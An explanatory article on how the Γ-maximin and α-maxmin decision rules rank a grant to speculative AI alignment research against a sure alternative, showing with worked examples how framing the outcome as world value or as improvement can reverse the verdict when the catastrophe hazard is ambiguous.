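# How Γ-maximin and α-maxmin rank speculative alignment research under different framings of the outcome

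## What are Γ-maximin and α-maxmin, and what choice does the funder face?

Γ-maximin and α-maxmin are rules for choosing between options when the chooser has a range of probabilities for what will happen rather than a single one. Under Γ-maximin, the chooser picks the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. Under α-maxmin, each option's score is a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values, with α as the weight on the lowest. Statisticians and economists developed both rules as alternatives to maximising expected utility, which requires a single probability for every event. Philosophers have since applied them to charitable giving, where a donor may have to choose between a modest good that is nearly certain and a huge one whose probability is hard to estimate.

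Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, contains some extreme cases of that choice. Some of its agendas are speculative, with a small, poorly known chance of success and a very large payoff if they succeed.

### Why there may be no single probability

The Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, has tried to formalise "heuristic arguments", machine-checkable explanations of a neural network's behaviour that would reveal when the network is acting for an unusual reason. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop a theory of agents that could be used to prove that a learning system will pursue its user's goals. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a programme intended to pair AI systems with a formal model of the world and proofs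 that their actions stay within stated safety limits.

It is hard to estimate the chance that a theoretical alignment agenda will avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. A donor to a well-studied health charity can look up trials. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that attempts to reduce the risk of human extinction get far less guidance from experiment or feedback, so their effectiveness is often largely guesswork. They apply this to advanced AI, nuclear war and biotechnology, but not to asteroids, where the estimates are better supported. Theoretical alignment work looks especially hard to assess, since there is no record of earlier agendas that did or did not prevent an AI catastrophe.

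Suppose one adviser puts the chance of success at one in a hundred and another at one in ten thousand. Averaging the two would give the funder a precise number that neither adviser believes and no evidence singles out. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) gives a similar example from climate science. When three plausible models give three different probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, scientists generally report the interval or all three numbers rather than an average. Uncertainty is called ambiguity when the evidence justifies only a range or a set of probabilities.

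The orthodox reply is that the funder has a single probability even if she cannot state it. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective expected utility, a rational person chooses as if she assigned one probability to each event, so the funder's choices would reveal hers. This reply works only if reasonable people's choices fit that pattern, which Daniel Ellsberg disputed.

### The two rules

The starting point for both rules is the credal set: the set of probability functions that the decision maker regards as reasonable. Call it C, and let P stand for any one member of it. Each P gives an option *a* an expected value, E<sub>P</sub>(*a*). The Γ-maximin score of the option is

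$$V_{\Gamma}(a) = \min_{P \in C} E_P(a)$$

and its α-maxmin score is

$$V_{\alpha}(a) = \alpha \min_{P \in C} E_P(a) + (1-\alpha) \max_{P \in C} E_P(a), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Statisticians use Γ for the set of probabilities, and economists mostly call Γ-maximin "maxmin expected utility". It is the same as α-maxmin with α = 1. When α = 0, the chooser considers only each option's best expected value.

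It helps to rewrite the second formula. Let M be the midpoint between the lowest and highest expected values and S half the distance between them. Then

$$V_{\alpha}(a) = M - (2\alpha - 1)S.$$

When α is above one half, ambiguity lowers the score in proportion to the width of the range, and when α is below one half, ambiguity raises it. At exactly one half, the score is the midpoint of the range. A weakness of the formula is that it uses only the two ends of the range. A single eccentric adviser whose view is included in C can therefore move the score, while a hundred advisers who agree on something in the middle have no effect on it.

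Sources differ on which expected value α weights. Buchak, who calls the rule α-maximin, attaches α to the highest expected value and 1 − α to the lowest, the opposite of the usage here. In her example, a day at the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if warm and 6 if hot, and the reasonable forecasts put its expected value anywhere between 3.3 and 4.7. She values the day at 3.65 for a person with α = 0.25. Under the convention used here, the same person has α = 0.75.

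### Ellsberg's urn

Ambiguity became a subject in its own right through an example with two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red. The second also holds only black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. Each bet names an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour. When asked to rank the four possible bets, many people do not care which colour they bet on but prefer the first urn to the second.

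No single probability can account for these preferences. If she assigns probabilities, someone who prefers black from the known urn to black from the unknown one must think black less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. Her matching preference for red means she also thinks red less than 50% likely there, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people violate Savage's postulates in such situations and don't wish to conform to them, yet still behave in a deliberate and orderly way.

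α-maxmin reproduces the pattern. Let the credal set for the unknown urn contain every probability of black from 0.4 to 0.6, and treat dollars as units of value. A bet on black from the known urn has an expected value of 50. From the unknown urn it has a lowest expected value of 40 and a highest of 60, so its score is

$$40\alpha + 60(1-\alpha) = 60 - 20\alpha.$$

This score is below 50 exactly when α is greater than 0.5. A bet on red has the same range and so gets the same score. An agent with α above 0.5 therefore prefers the known urn for both colours, as Ellsberg's subjects do.

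A footnote in the 2022 working paper by Greaves and colleagues reverses this result, stating that the agent prefers the ambiguous urn when α exceeds 0.5. This must be a slip, because the same footnote describes α = 1 as the extreme of ambiguity aversion, and at α = 1 the ambiguous bet scores 40 while the known bet scores 50. A later footnote gives the correct direction for a variant in which a win on the known urn saves 10 lives and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. In that variant, the agent prefers the known urn only if α is above roughly 0.62, because the larger prize partly offsets the ambiguity.

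People show the same reluctance outside urn experiments. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) recounts a study by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky in which pedestrians on the Berkeley campus offered about $41 on average for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and about $25 for equivalent bets on Istanbul. Some experiments, however, have found people who seek ambiguity out. Researchers disagree about how to measure a person's α, though *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports fitted values just above one half for most of its 154 subjects.

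### Where the rules come from

Abraham Wald brought worst-case reasoning into statistics. In 1950 he recommended minimising the greatest expected loss when the experimenter has no prior probability distribution or does not know it. Leonid Hurwicz thought in 1951 that this wrongly ignored the best case, and proposed weighing the best case against the worst with fixed weights. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that the weights could instead vary with the gap between best and worst, or with their ratio. Hurwicz also gave a first characterisation of all the rules that depend only on the two extremes, which Kenneth Arrow later helped him refine.

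Savage had derived his rule from axioms about rational preference, but neither proposal yet had such a derivation. Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied one for the worst-case rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, usually cited in its 1989 journal version). They kept most of the standard axioms (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for whatever is at least as good in every state of the world) and weakened the independence axiom. In its usual form, independence requires that if a person prefers *f* to *g*, she also prefers a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, for any third option *h*. Their weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires this only when *h* is a constant, an option with the same result in every state.

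The independence axiom is weakened to allow for hedging. With the unknown urn, splitting a $100 bet into $50 on black and $50 on red pays $50 whichever colour is drawn, although each half on its own is ambiguous. A person who dislikes ambiguity can sensibly prefer the split bet to a $100 bet on either colour, which full independence forbids. A further axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either one. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed and convex set of probabilities.

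Ghirardato and colleagues (2004) gave corresponding axioms for α-maxmin. They dropped the assumption of uncertainty aversion, so that a person might like ambiguity or dislike it, and separated the ambiguity she perceives (her set C) from her attitude to it. They then added the assumption that she is indifferent between two options with the same range of expected values across C. Her score for an option must then be a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values in its range, with a constant α, so anyone who accepts the axioms must reject Hurwicz's variable weights. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) lists a good deal of later work on variants of the rule.

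Once a funder's credal set is fixed, Γ-maximin is the most ambiguity-averse policy available to her, as Ghirardato and colleagues stress. Her caution can come from a wide credal set or a high α, and the two are easy to confuse. The theorems give only limited help in choosing either. They start from a person's preferences and derive the set C that would explain them, but a funder who wants advice has to start with a set that her evidence supports, and no axiom supplies that.

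### The funder's options

A funder has one grant to make. She can leave the money unspent, fund a speculative agenda, or spend the same sum on an alternative that adds a known benefit *b* whatever happens. The hazard, *p*, is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the agenda gets no funding. The agenda's efficacy, *s*, is the probability that, once funded, it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The catastrophe destroys value L. In this example, L is 1,000 units and *b* is 0.3. These figures and the probabilities used with them are illustrative, not estimates.

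Three states of the world matter, and the value of each option in each of them is as follows.

| | No catastrophe coming | Catastrophe the agenda would avert | Catastrophe the agenda would not avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − p | ps | p(1 − s) |
| Do not fund | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Fund the agenda | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Sure alternative | 0.3 | −999.7 | −999.7 |

Multiplying along the rows gives expected values of −pL for not funding, −p(1 − s)L for funding, and −pL + b for the sure alternative. The model leaves out a lot, most obviously the chance that alignment research makes things worse.

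With sharp probabilities, the choice is easy. Funding beats the sure alternative when psL is greater than b, which here means that the product of hazard and efficacy must exceed 0.0003. If the hazard is 0.1 and the efficacy is 0.01, not funding is worth −100, the sure alternative −99.7 and the agenda −99, so the agenda wins. If the efficacy is only 0.001, the agenda is worth −99.9 and loses to the sure alternative. At this hazard, the decision depends on whether the efficacy is above or below 0.003, which advisers who disagree by a factor of a hundred cannot settle.

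The table also shows why Γ-maximin should not be confused with plain maximin, the older and cruder rule of choosing the option whose worst *outcome* is best. The worst outcomes are −1,000 for not funding, −1,000 for funding and −999.7 for the sure alternative. Plain maximin ignores probabilities, so it favours the sure alternative whenever the hazard is above zero and efficacy is less than certain, even for an agenda that would avert 99 catastrophes in 100. Γ-maximin takes probabilities into account by comparing each option's worst *expected value* across the credal set. The two rules coincide only in the limiting case where the funder regards every probability function as reasonable.

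Aversion to ambiguity is also different from aversion to risk. Buchak, who traces what each attitude implies for giving, treats the two as independent. An attitude to risk concerns how much weight a consequence should get when its probability is given, and an attitude to ambiguity concerns what to do when one is unsure of the probability itself. Suppose the funder knows that the hazard is 0.1 and the efficacy 0.01, so the agenda has one chance in a thousand of making any difference. Her credal set then has a single member, the lowest and highest expected values are equal, and she should fund the agenda under both rules at any α. If she still refuses because the chance is so small, she is averse to risk, and neither rule justifies her refusal.

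### Three ways to frame the outcome

When the hazard *p* ranges from p_lo to p_hi, or the efficacy *s* from s_lo to s_hi, the funder must decide what to score. In the research-only framing, she treats the hazard as one known number, so only the agenda's success is ambiguous. In the difference framing, the hazard is ambiguous too, and she scores each option by how much it improves on doing nothing: 0 for not funding, psL for the agenda and b for the sure alternative. In the world framing, the hazard is also ambiguous, but she scores each option by the total value of the resulting world, including any catastrophe.

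Switching between the difference and world framings adds −pL to every option or removes it, which does not change the ranking for someone who maximises expected value with a single probability. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, adding the same constant to every option also leaves the ranking unchanged. But −pL is a constant only if the funder knows the hazard. When she does not, the probability function that gives an option its lowest score in one framing may not give it its lowest score in the other.

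## What do the rules say when only the success of the research is uncertain?

Suppose the funder knows that the hazard is 0.1 and is unsure only about the agenda's efficacy, which her advisers put anywhere between 0.001 and 0.01. With these illustrative figures, the expected gain from funding the agenda, psL, ranges from 0.1 to 1.0, while the sure alternative gains 0.3. A funder who follows Γ-maximin chooses the option with the highest minimum expected gain, so she turns the agenda down because 0.1 is less than 0.3.

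She does this although most of the range favours the grant. Funding is better at any efficacy above 0.003, which covers 78% of the interval (or 52% if she counts in orders of magnitude, which may suit advisers who disagree by a factor of ten). The midpoint is a gain of 0.55, nearly twice the sure benefit, and a funder who used α-maxmin with α = 0.5 would make the grant. Efficacy makes no difference to the other two options, so the lowest efficacy is always the worst case for funding, and a Γ-maximin funder chooses exactly as if she were certain that the efficacy is 0.001. She makes the grant only if

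$$p \, s_{lo} L > b.$$

A result that raised the most optimistic estimate from 0.01 to 0.1 would not change her choice. At this hazard, she would choose differently only if the evidence ruled out efficacies below 0.003.

### Calling failure a catastrophe

It may seem that she refuses because she describes failure too mildly. If a failed grant means "no result", the worst she can do by funding is to forgo a small benefit. If it means that a catastrophe goes ahead, failure looks far worse, and perhaps a pessimist would then pay to prevent it. But when she knows the hazard, the change of description makes no difference:

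| | Improvement on doing nothing | Value of the resulting world |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fund | 0 | −100 |
| Sure alternative | 0.3 | −99.7 |
| Agenda, lowest expected value | 0.1 | −99.9 |
| Agenda, highest expected value | 1.0 | −99.0 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is 100 lower than its neighbour, and neither rule is sensitive to that. If a constant *c* is added to an option, its lowest and highest expected values both rise by *c*. The weights α and 1 − α add up to one, so

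$$V_{\alpha}(a + c) = V_{\alpha}(a) + c.$$

The catastrophe acts as a constant here because every probability function in the credal set gives it a probability of 0.1, and hence an expected loss of 100, even though the actual loss is 1,000 in some states and zero in others. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an option's result in a given state can itself be a lottery with known odds, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 is a constant if it is the same in every state.

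The property follows from Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom. Under Γ-maximin, the agenda is as good as a sure gain of 0.1. The axiom implies that the two remain equally good if the funder mixes each of them half and half with a sure loss of 100, which makes both worth −49.95. It also implies that doubling every payoff doesn't change any ranking, so the agenda with 100 subtracted is as good as a sure −99.9, as in the table. Gilboa and Schmeidler think this axiom is more appealing than full independence because mixtures with a constant are easier to picture, which makes people less likely to reverse their preferences when they consider them.

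People do not always satisfy certainty-independence, which requires their aversion to ambiguity to stay constant as they become better off. In an experiment by Baillon and Placido, cited in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024), it stayed constant for roughly 40% of the subjects but fell for another 40%. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) drops this requirement and lets the weight a person gives to an event vary with how good her overall prospects are. In one version of the model, she still judges by the worst case, but the set of probabilities she considers can widen or narrow as her prospects change.

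A funder like that could reach different verdicts in the two columns of the table. She might consider efficacies from 0.004 upwards when she thinks only about improvements, but from 0.001 upwards when she thinks about a world with a 10% chance of catastrophe. She would then fund the agenda in the first case and refuse in the second. This may well describe people better than either rule does, but it is less attractive as advice because her evidence about the agenda is the same in both cases.

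### Larger stakes

Suppose the known hazard is 0.4 rather than 0.1. The agenda's expected gain then runs from 0.4 to 4.0. Even the lowest figure exceeds 0.3, so a Γ-maximin funder supports the agenda. With the other figures unchanged, she does so at any known hazard above 0.3. She would also support it at a hazard of 0.1 if the catastrophe destroyed more than 3,000 units.

She now chooses the agenda because success prevents more expected harm, while the sure alternative is still worth 0.3. Her choice doesn't depend on whether she considers the catastrophe. When she evaluates the resulting world, the agenda's lowest expected value is −399.6 and the sure alternative's is −399.7, so the agenda wins by 0.1, just as it does when she looks only at improvements. If the sure alternative's benefit had also grown fourfold, to 1.2, she would refuse the agenda again, because multiplying all the payoffs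 by the same number doesn't change their ranking.

This makes it easy to misread why a pessimist starts funding alignment research after becoming more worried about AI. If she has raised her estimate of the hazard from one known number to another, she is funding the research because the stakes are larger. The framing of the outcome can reverse her choice only when the hazard itself is ambiguous.

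### Steady programmes, insurance and lotteries

Buchak reaches a similar result when she compares three kinds of charity. A steady increase programme does a small, fixed amount of good for certain. Her approximate real-world examples are the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticidal nets, and GiveDirectly, which gives money to people in need. Existential insurance lowers the small probability of a massively bad event, as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons might. An existential lottery raises the small probability of a massively good one, such as the colonisation of Mars. In these terms, a speculative alignment agenda is existential insurance, and the funder's sure alternative is a steady increase programme.

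Buchak assigns a utility of −100 to the bad event, 100 to the good event, and 0 to the neutral event, in which neither happens. Insurance moves a probability of 0.01 from the bad event to the neutral one, and the lottery moves 0.01 from the neutral event to the good one. The steady programme adds just over 1 unit of utility in the neutral event and, for simplicity, nothing in the other two. Each programme therefore adds exactly 1 to expected utility, so someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent among them.

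She then makes the effects of insurance and the lottery ambiguous. Each changes the relevant probability by somewhere between 0.01 − d and 0.01 + d, where the spread d is at most 0.01. (She calls the spread *s*, which here already stands for efficacy.) The expected gain from either programme runs from 1 − 100d to 1 + 100d. With α as the weight on the lowest value, both score

$$1 - (2\alpha - 1)\,100d,$$

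while the steady programme still scores 1. The steady programme comes first whenever α is above one half, and last whenever α is below it. If d is 0.005, a Γ-maximin donor gives insurance and the lottery 0.5 each, and a donor with α = 0.75 gives each of them 0.75.

The ambiguity-averse donor is indifferent between insurance and the lottery, because the two programmes have the same spread and an expected value counts 100 units equally whether they prevent a disaster or add to what is already good. By contrast, a donor who is risk-averse in Buchak's sense gives extra weight to the worse outcomes, so she prefers insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery. A donor averse to both risk and ambiguity might put either insurance or the steady programme first, depending on which aversion is stronger.

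Buchak's comparison is a less demanding test than the funder's choice because her programmes have equal expected values at the midpoint, so ambiguity only has to break a tie. The Γ-maximin funder, by contrast, gives up a midpoint gain of 0.55 to secure 0.3.

The donor's ranking also depends on Buchak's assumption that the bad event has a single known probability before anyone gives. The status quo therefore has one expected value, which enters every programme's score as a constant. If the danger were ambiguous but the cut in probability did not depend on its size, the worst case for each programme would include the same highest probability of disaster, and the differences between programmes would stay the same. The ranking changes when the cut is larger where the danger is larger. For example, insurance that completely removed an ambiguous danger would also remove the ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse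 donor would rank it first if it still averaged 0.01 at the midpoint.

### Tiny probabilities and thin evidence

One defence of the pessimist's refusal is that it keeps her from chasing tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Philosophers call the opposing view "fanaticism". It holds that for any sure good and any nonzero probability, however small, there is a finite good large enough that the small chance of it is better. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting this view has severe drawbacks, such as making rankings depend on remote events that none of the options affect.

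Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a version limited to rescues. Suppose a boat can head for an island with one person, which it is certain to reach, or an island with four, which it has a one in three chance of reaching. If nobody knows which of the five people is on which island, each has a 3 in 15 chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island is better for everyone, and it is hard to see why finding out who is where should change that. The argument extends to any positive probability of reaching the large island, provided enough people are there.

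Even if fanaticism is a mistake, Γ-maximin does little to prevent it. If the lowest efficacy in the funder's range is above zero, a large enough loss L makes the agenda's worst-case gain exceed any sure benefit. Kowalczyk shows the same for a rule that ranks one option above another only if it is better under every admissible probability. A range of probabilities blocks his argument only if it comes arbitrarily close to zero. If the funder's range of efficacies includes zero, the agenda's worst-case gain is zero however large L is, so under Γ-maximin it can never beat the sure alternative. One adviser who thinks the research might be worthless is enough to put zero in the range, if the funder finds that view reasonable. Under α-maxmin with α below 1, the agenda still wins the grant when L is large enough, because the rule gives some weight to the highest expected value.

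Γ-maximin counts a funder's lack of knowledge about a project against it, not small probabilities as such. A funder who knew both the hazard and the efficacy would accept one chance in a thousand of averting the catastrophe. But a funder who knows only that a training scheme for researchers has between a 10% and a 100% chance of working, and is worth 1 unit if it works, turns it down, although it may well be certain to succeed. The scheme's expected gain runs from 0.1 to 1.0, exactly like the agenda's.

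The charity evaluator GiveWell complained in 2016 that explicit expected-value calculations do not penalise ignorance. If someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that the same money would save two lives through medical research, the calculation favours funding the research. Askell (2017) quotes this complaint in *The Moral Value of Information* and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that when two projects have the same expected value, a donor should generally prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because the donor can learn more from it.

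In Askell's example, doctors cannot tell two diseases apart. Each of two well-tested drugs gives a patient 5 extra years on average, while a new drug is equally likely to give 2 years or 10. Doctors who go by expected value prescribe the new drug, because its average is 6. A $5,000 trial would show which figure is right. If the new drug gives only 2 years, they can switch back to an old one and gain 3 years per patient, so the trial adds an average of 1.5 years for every future patient. Askell says the trial is better than spending the money on treatment once there are more than 2,000 patients, though at $100 a treatment her figures seem to imply only 200.

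However, equal expected value is a large assumption. In *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (2019), Askell allows that someone with a sceptical prior may need substantial positive evidence before she expects any project to do much better than nothing. A funder with such a prior can justify refusing the agenda without using Γ-maximin. If the efficacy is either 0.001 or 0.01, a funder who maximises expected value refuses when she gives the higher figure a probability below 22%. She can argue about that probability with people who disagree, and revise it if the research goes better than she expected.

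Kowalczyk explains people's hesitation differently. He imagines a reliable expert who says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If that estimate could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so the donor should be quite unsure whether donating beats saving one life for certain. Similarly, the funder's range of 0.1 to 1.0 includes values both below and above the sure 0.3. This is a reason to be unsure which option is better, but Γ-maximin goes further and ranks the sure one first.

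The case against the penalty is strongest when the funder can study the agenda before deciding. If a pilot would reveal whether the efficacy is 0.001 or 0.01, an expected-value maximiser who gives the higher figure a 20% chance would give up as much as 0.14 units to run it, even though she would refuse the agenda without it. The pilot gives her a 20% chance of 1.0 and an 80% chance of falling back on 0.3. A Γ-maximin funder whose credal set includes certainty that the lower figure is right would give up nothing, because in her worst case the pilot confirms that figure and she ends up with the 0.3 she could have had anyway. Under α-maxmin with α = 0.9, she would give up at most 0.07. Ye points out in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the principle that free evidence is always worth gathering fails on nonclassical decision theories in general.

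No real pilot in theoretical alignment would give such a clear answer, and a long delay could be dangerous if the threat is near. Evidence may also narrow a very wide range of probabilities less than one would hope. According to *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, people who start with a maximally divergent set of probabilities can fail to revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. Still, a funder who refuses an agenda because nobody has studied it well, and then sees no value in studying it, is too suspicious of long shots.

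## Why can uncertainty about catastrophe reverse the verdict?

Suppose the funder is now also unsure about the hazard. Her advisers put it anywhere between 0.02 and 0.40. They still put the efficacy between 0.001 and 0.01, and she regards every combination of the two as reasonable. With these illustrative figures, a funder who follows Γ-maximin makes the grant if she scores the resulting world, but refuses it if she scores the improvement over doing nothing.

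The extreme expected values lie at the ends of the two ranges, so four combinations are enough to find them:

| Hazard | Efficacy | Do not fund | Sure alternative | Fund the agenda | Agenda's improvement on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 | −20 | −19.7 | −19.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −20 | −19.7 | −19.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.001 | −400 | −399.7 | −399.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | −400 | −399.7 | −396.0 | 4.0 |

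In the world framing, she compares the lowest value of each option: −400 for not funding, −399.7 for the sure alternative and −399.6 for the agenda. She chooses the agenda by a margin of 0.1. In the difference framing, the agenda's smallest improvement over not funding is 0.02, while the sure alternative's improvement is 0.3 in every row, so she refuses the agenda.

She uses the same evidence, credal set and rule in both calculations, but the worst case is a different hazard in each, because a high hazard makes the world worse but makes a grant to reduce it more valuable. When she scores the resulting world, the worst case is a high hazard. Even weak research is worth something then, since one chance in a thousand of averting a catastrophe is worth 0.4 units when the hazard is 0.40. When she scores improvements, the worst case is a low hazard, which would mean the grant was wasted.

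With these figures, the hazard matters more than the efficacy. If the hazard is 0.02, the sure alternative is better even at the highest efficacy anyone thinks possible, but if it is 0.40, the agenda is better even at the lowest efficacy. A funder who used the midpoints, a hazard of 0.21 and an efficacy of 0.0055, would expect the agenda to gain about 1.16 units and would fund it under either framing.

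### The funding conditions

Funding the agenda leaves a world worth −p(1 − s)L. Because s is less than one, this value falls as the hazard rises, and it rises with the efficacy. Its lowest point is therefore at p_hi and s_lo. The sure alternative, worth −pL + b, is also at its lowest at p_hi. In the world framing, a Γ-maximin funder supports the agenda when

$$-p_{hi}(1-s_{lo})L > -p_{hi}L + b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p_{hi}\, s_{lo}\, L > b.$$

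In the difference framing, the agenda is worth psL, which is lowest when both the hazard and the efficacy are at their lowest. She supports it when

$$p_{lo}\, s_{lo}\, L > b.$$

So in one framing she chooses as if she knew the hazard was 0.40, and in the other as if she knew it was 0.02. At an efficacy of 0.001, the agenda beats the sure alternative only if the hazard is above 0.3, and the framings disagree because 0.3 lies between those two values. They would agree if the sure alternative were much better or much worse. She would fund the agenda in both framings if b were below 0.02 and in neither if b were above 0.4, so including the catastrophe in the framing does not guarantee a grant.

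If she knew that the hazard was 0.21, the agenda's lowest gain would be 0.21 and she would refuse to fund the agenda in both framings. If she knew only that the hazard lay between 0.02 and 0.40, a range with the same midpoint, she would fund it in the world framing. Ambiguity about the hazard can therefore count in the agenda's favour, unlike ambiguity about the efficacy, which could only count against it.

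New evidence about the hazard also affects her choice differently in the two framings. Suppose a study rules out every hazard above 0.25. In the world framing, the agenda's lowest value becomes −249.75, which is below the sure alternative's −249.7, so she withdraws the grant. In the difference framing, her choice doesn't change, because the agenda's lowest gain is still 0.02. If a study instead ruled out every hazard below 0.35, the agenda's lowest gain would rise to 0.35 and she would fund it in the difference framing, while her choice in the world framing would stay the same.

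### The agenda as a hedge

The value of the world with the agenda funded is −pL, the world's value if she does nothing, plus psL, the value the agenda adds. The lowest values of these two terms are −400 and 0.02, which add up to −399.98. But these occur at different hazards, 0.40 and 0.02, so they cannot occur together. The agenda adds most when the hazard is highest, which is also when the world is worst, so the lowest value of the sum is −399.6, or 0.38 better.

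A split bet has the same advantage over a bet on one colour in Ellsberg's unknown urn. The sure alternative adds 0.3 at every hazard, so it hedges nothing. In the difference framing, the agenda loses its advantage as a hedge because the funder has removed the danger it offsets.

Buchak notes that an ambiguity-averse donor can have reason to support a charity whose work offsets ambiguity already in the world. In one of her examples, every $100 given to either of two charities adds 1 or 2 units of good. The first charity's chance of adding 2 units is either 0.25 or 0.75, and the two charities' chances sum to 1. The lowest expected gain from a $200 gift to either charity is therefore 2.5 units, so a Γ-maximin donor who considers only her own gift is indifferent between them.

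Suppose someone else has already given $200 to the first charity. If the donor gives her $200 to the same charity, the lowest expected value of the two gifts together is 5. If she gives to the second charity, their expected value is 6 whichever chance is correct. A donor who scores the total should therefore choose the second charity, although both options look equally good when she scores only her own gift. Buchak observes that someone who cares about the difference her own money makes treats the status quo as free of ambiguity by definition.

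### Why the change goes only one way

The two framings are related by an inequality that holds for any two options *f* and *g* and any credal set C:

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P(f-g) \;\le\; \min_{P \in C} E_P(f) - \min_{P \in C} E_P(g).$$

To prove it, let Q be a probability function in C that gives *f* its lowest expected value. Expected values add up, so

$$E_Q(f) = E_Q(f-g) + E_Q(g).$$

On the right, the first term is at least the lowest expected value of *f* − *g* in C, and the second is at least the lowest expected value of *g*. The lowest expected value of *f* is therefore at least the sum of those two minimums. Subtracting the lowest expected value of *g* from both sides gives the inequality.

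Theorists of imprecise probability call this property superadditivity. It is one of the three conditions that define a "coherent lower prevision", their term for this kind of lowest expected value.

Let *f* be the world with the agenda funded and *g* the world with the sure alternative. Subtracting the expected value of *g* from that of *f* cancels −pL and leaves psL − b. Because b is the same under every probability function, the lowest value of this difference is the agenda's lowest gain minus b. The left side of the inequality is therefore positive exactly when the funder would choose the agenda in the difference framing, and the right side is positive exactly when she would choose it in the world framing. In the running example, the left side is −0.28 and the right side is 0.1.

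If the left side is positive, so is the right side. A Γ-maximin funder who supports the agenda in the difference framing must therefore also support it in the world framing. Against a sure alternative, switching from the difference framing to the world framing can change her decision only from refusal to funding.

The inequality holds even if some combinations of hazard and efficacy are unreasonable, though the funding conditions above may need to change if the advisers who fear a high hazard also hold particular views about the research. The argument depends on the alternative having a sure benefit. If that benefit were also ambiguous, the lowest difference between the two gains would not generally equal the difference between their lowest values, and the comparison could shift in either direction. The proof covers only lowest expected values, so it doesn't establish the result for a funder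 whose α is below 1.

### Diagnosis and treatment

The closest established result comes from health economics. *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) found that ambiguity aversion makes a doctor more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, meaning she doesn't know how likely the patient is to be ill, and less inclined to treat when the effect of the treatment is ambiguous. An ambiguous diagnosis corresponds to an ambiguous hazard, and an ambiguous treatment effect to an ambiguous efficacy.

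Their main analysis uses the smooth ambiguity model, in which a person assigns probabilities to the probabilities themselves and gives extra weight to those under which she expects to do badly. A supplement, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, extends both results to Γ-maximin and α-maxmin. Let the probability of illness range from p₁ to p_n. Illness lowers expected utility whether or not the doctor treats, so p_n is the worst case for both choices and p₁ the best. Expected utility changes in a straight line with the probability of illness. Under α-maxmin, she therefore chooses as if she were certain that this probability was

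$$q = \alpha p_n + (1-\alpha)p_1.$$

Raising α raises q, and a patient who is more likely to be ill has more to gain from treatment. When the treatment's effect is ambiguous instead, the patient is certainly ill and p is the probability that treatment fails. The same formula then gives the failure rate the doctor acts on, and raising α raises that rate, which makes treatment less attractive.

Some invented numbers show how the diagnostic case works. Suppose utility is 100 for a healthy patient left alone, 90 for a healthy patient who suffers the side effects of treatment, 60 for a sick patient who gets treatment and 20 for a sick patient who does not. Treatment raises utility by 40 if the patient is sick and lowers it by 10 if not, so it is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 0.2. If the reasonable range for that probability is 0.05 to 0.25, a doctor who uses the midpoint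 of 0.15 does not treat. A doctor with α above 0.75 acts on a probability above 0.2, so she treats. At α = 1, she uses a probability of 0.25, which gives an expected utility of 82.5 with treatment and 80 without.

This result about ambiguous diagnoses depends on the world framing, which scores the patient's resulting health. The difference framing instead scores treatment by how much it improves on leaving the patient alone. The expected improvement is 50p − 10, which runs from −7.5 to 2.5. Under Γ-maximin, the verdict reverses and the doctor refuses to treat, because she is now guarding against giving a healthy patient side effects for no benefit. When only the treatment's effect is ambiguous, the framing makes no difference, because leaving the patient alone has a known value. The same was true when the funder knew the hazard.

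*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) attributes the two medical results to the spread in expected utility. Treatment narrows the spread when the diagnosis is ambiguous and widens it when the treatment's effect is ambiguous. In the invented example, the patient's expected utility ranges from 80 to 96 without treatment, but only from 82.5 to 88.5 with it.

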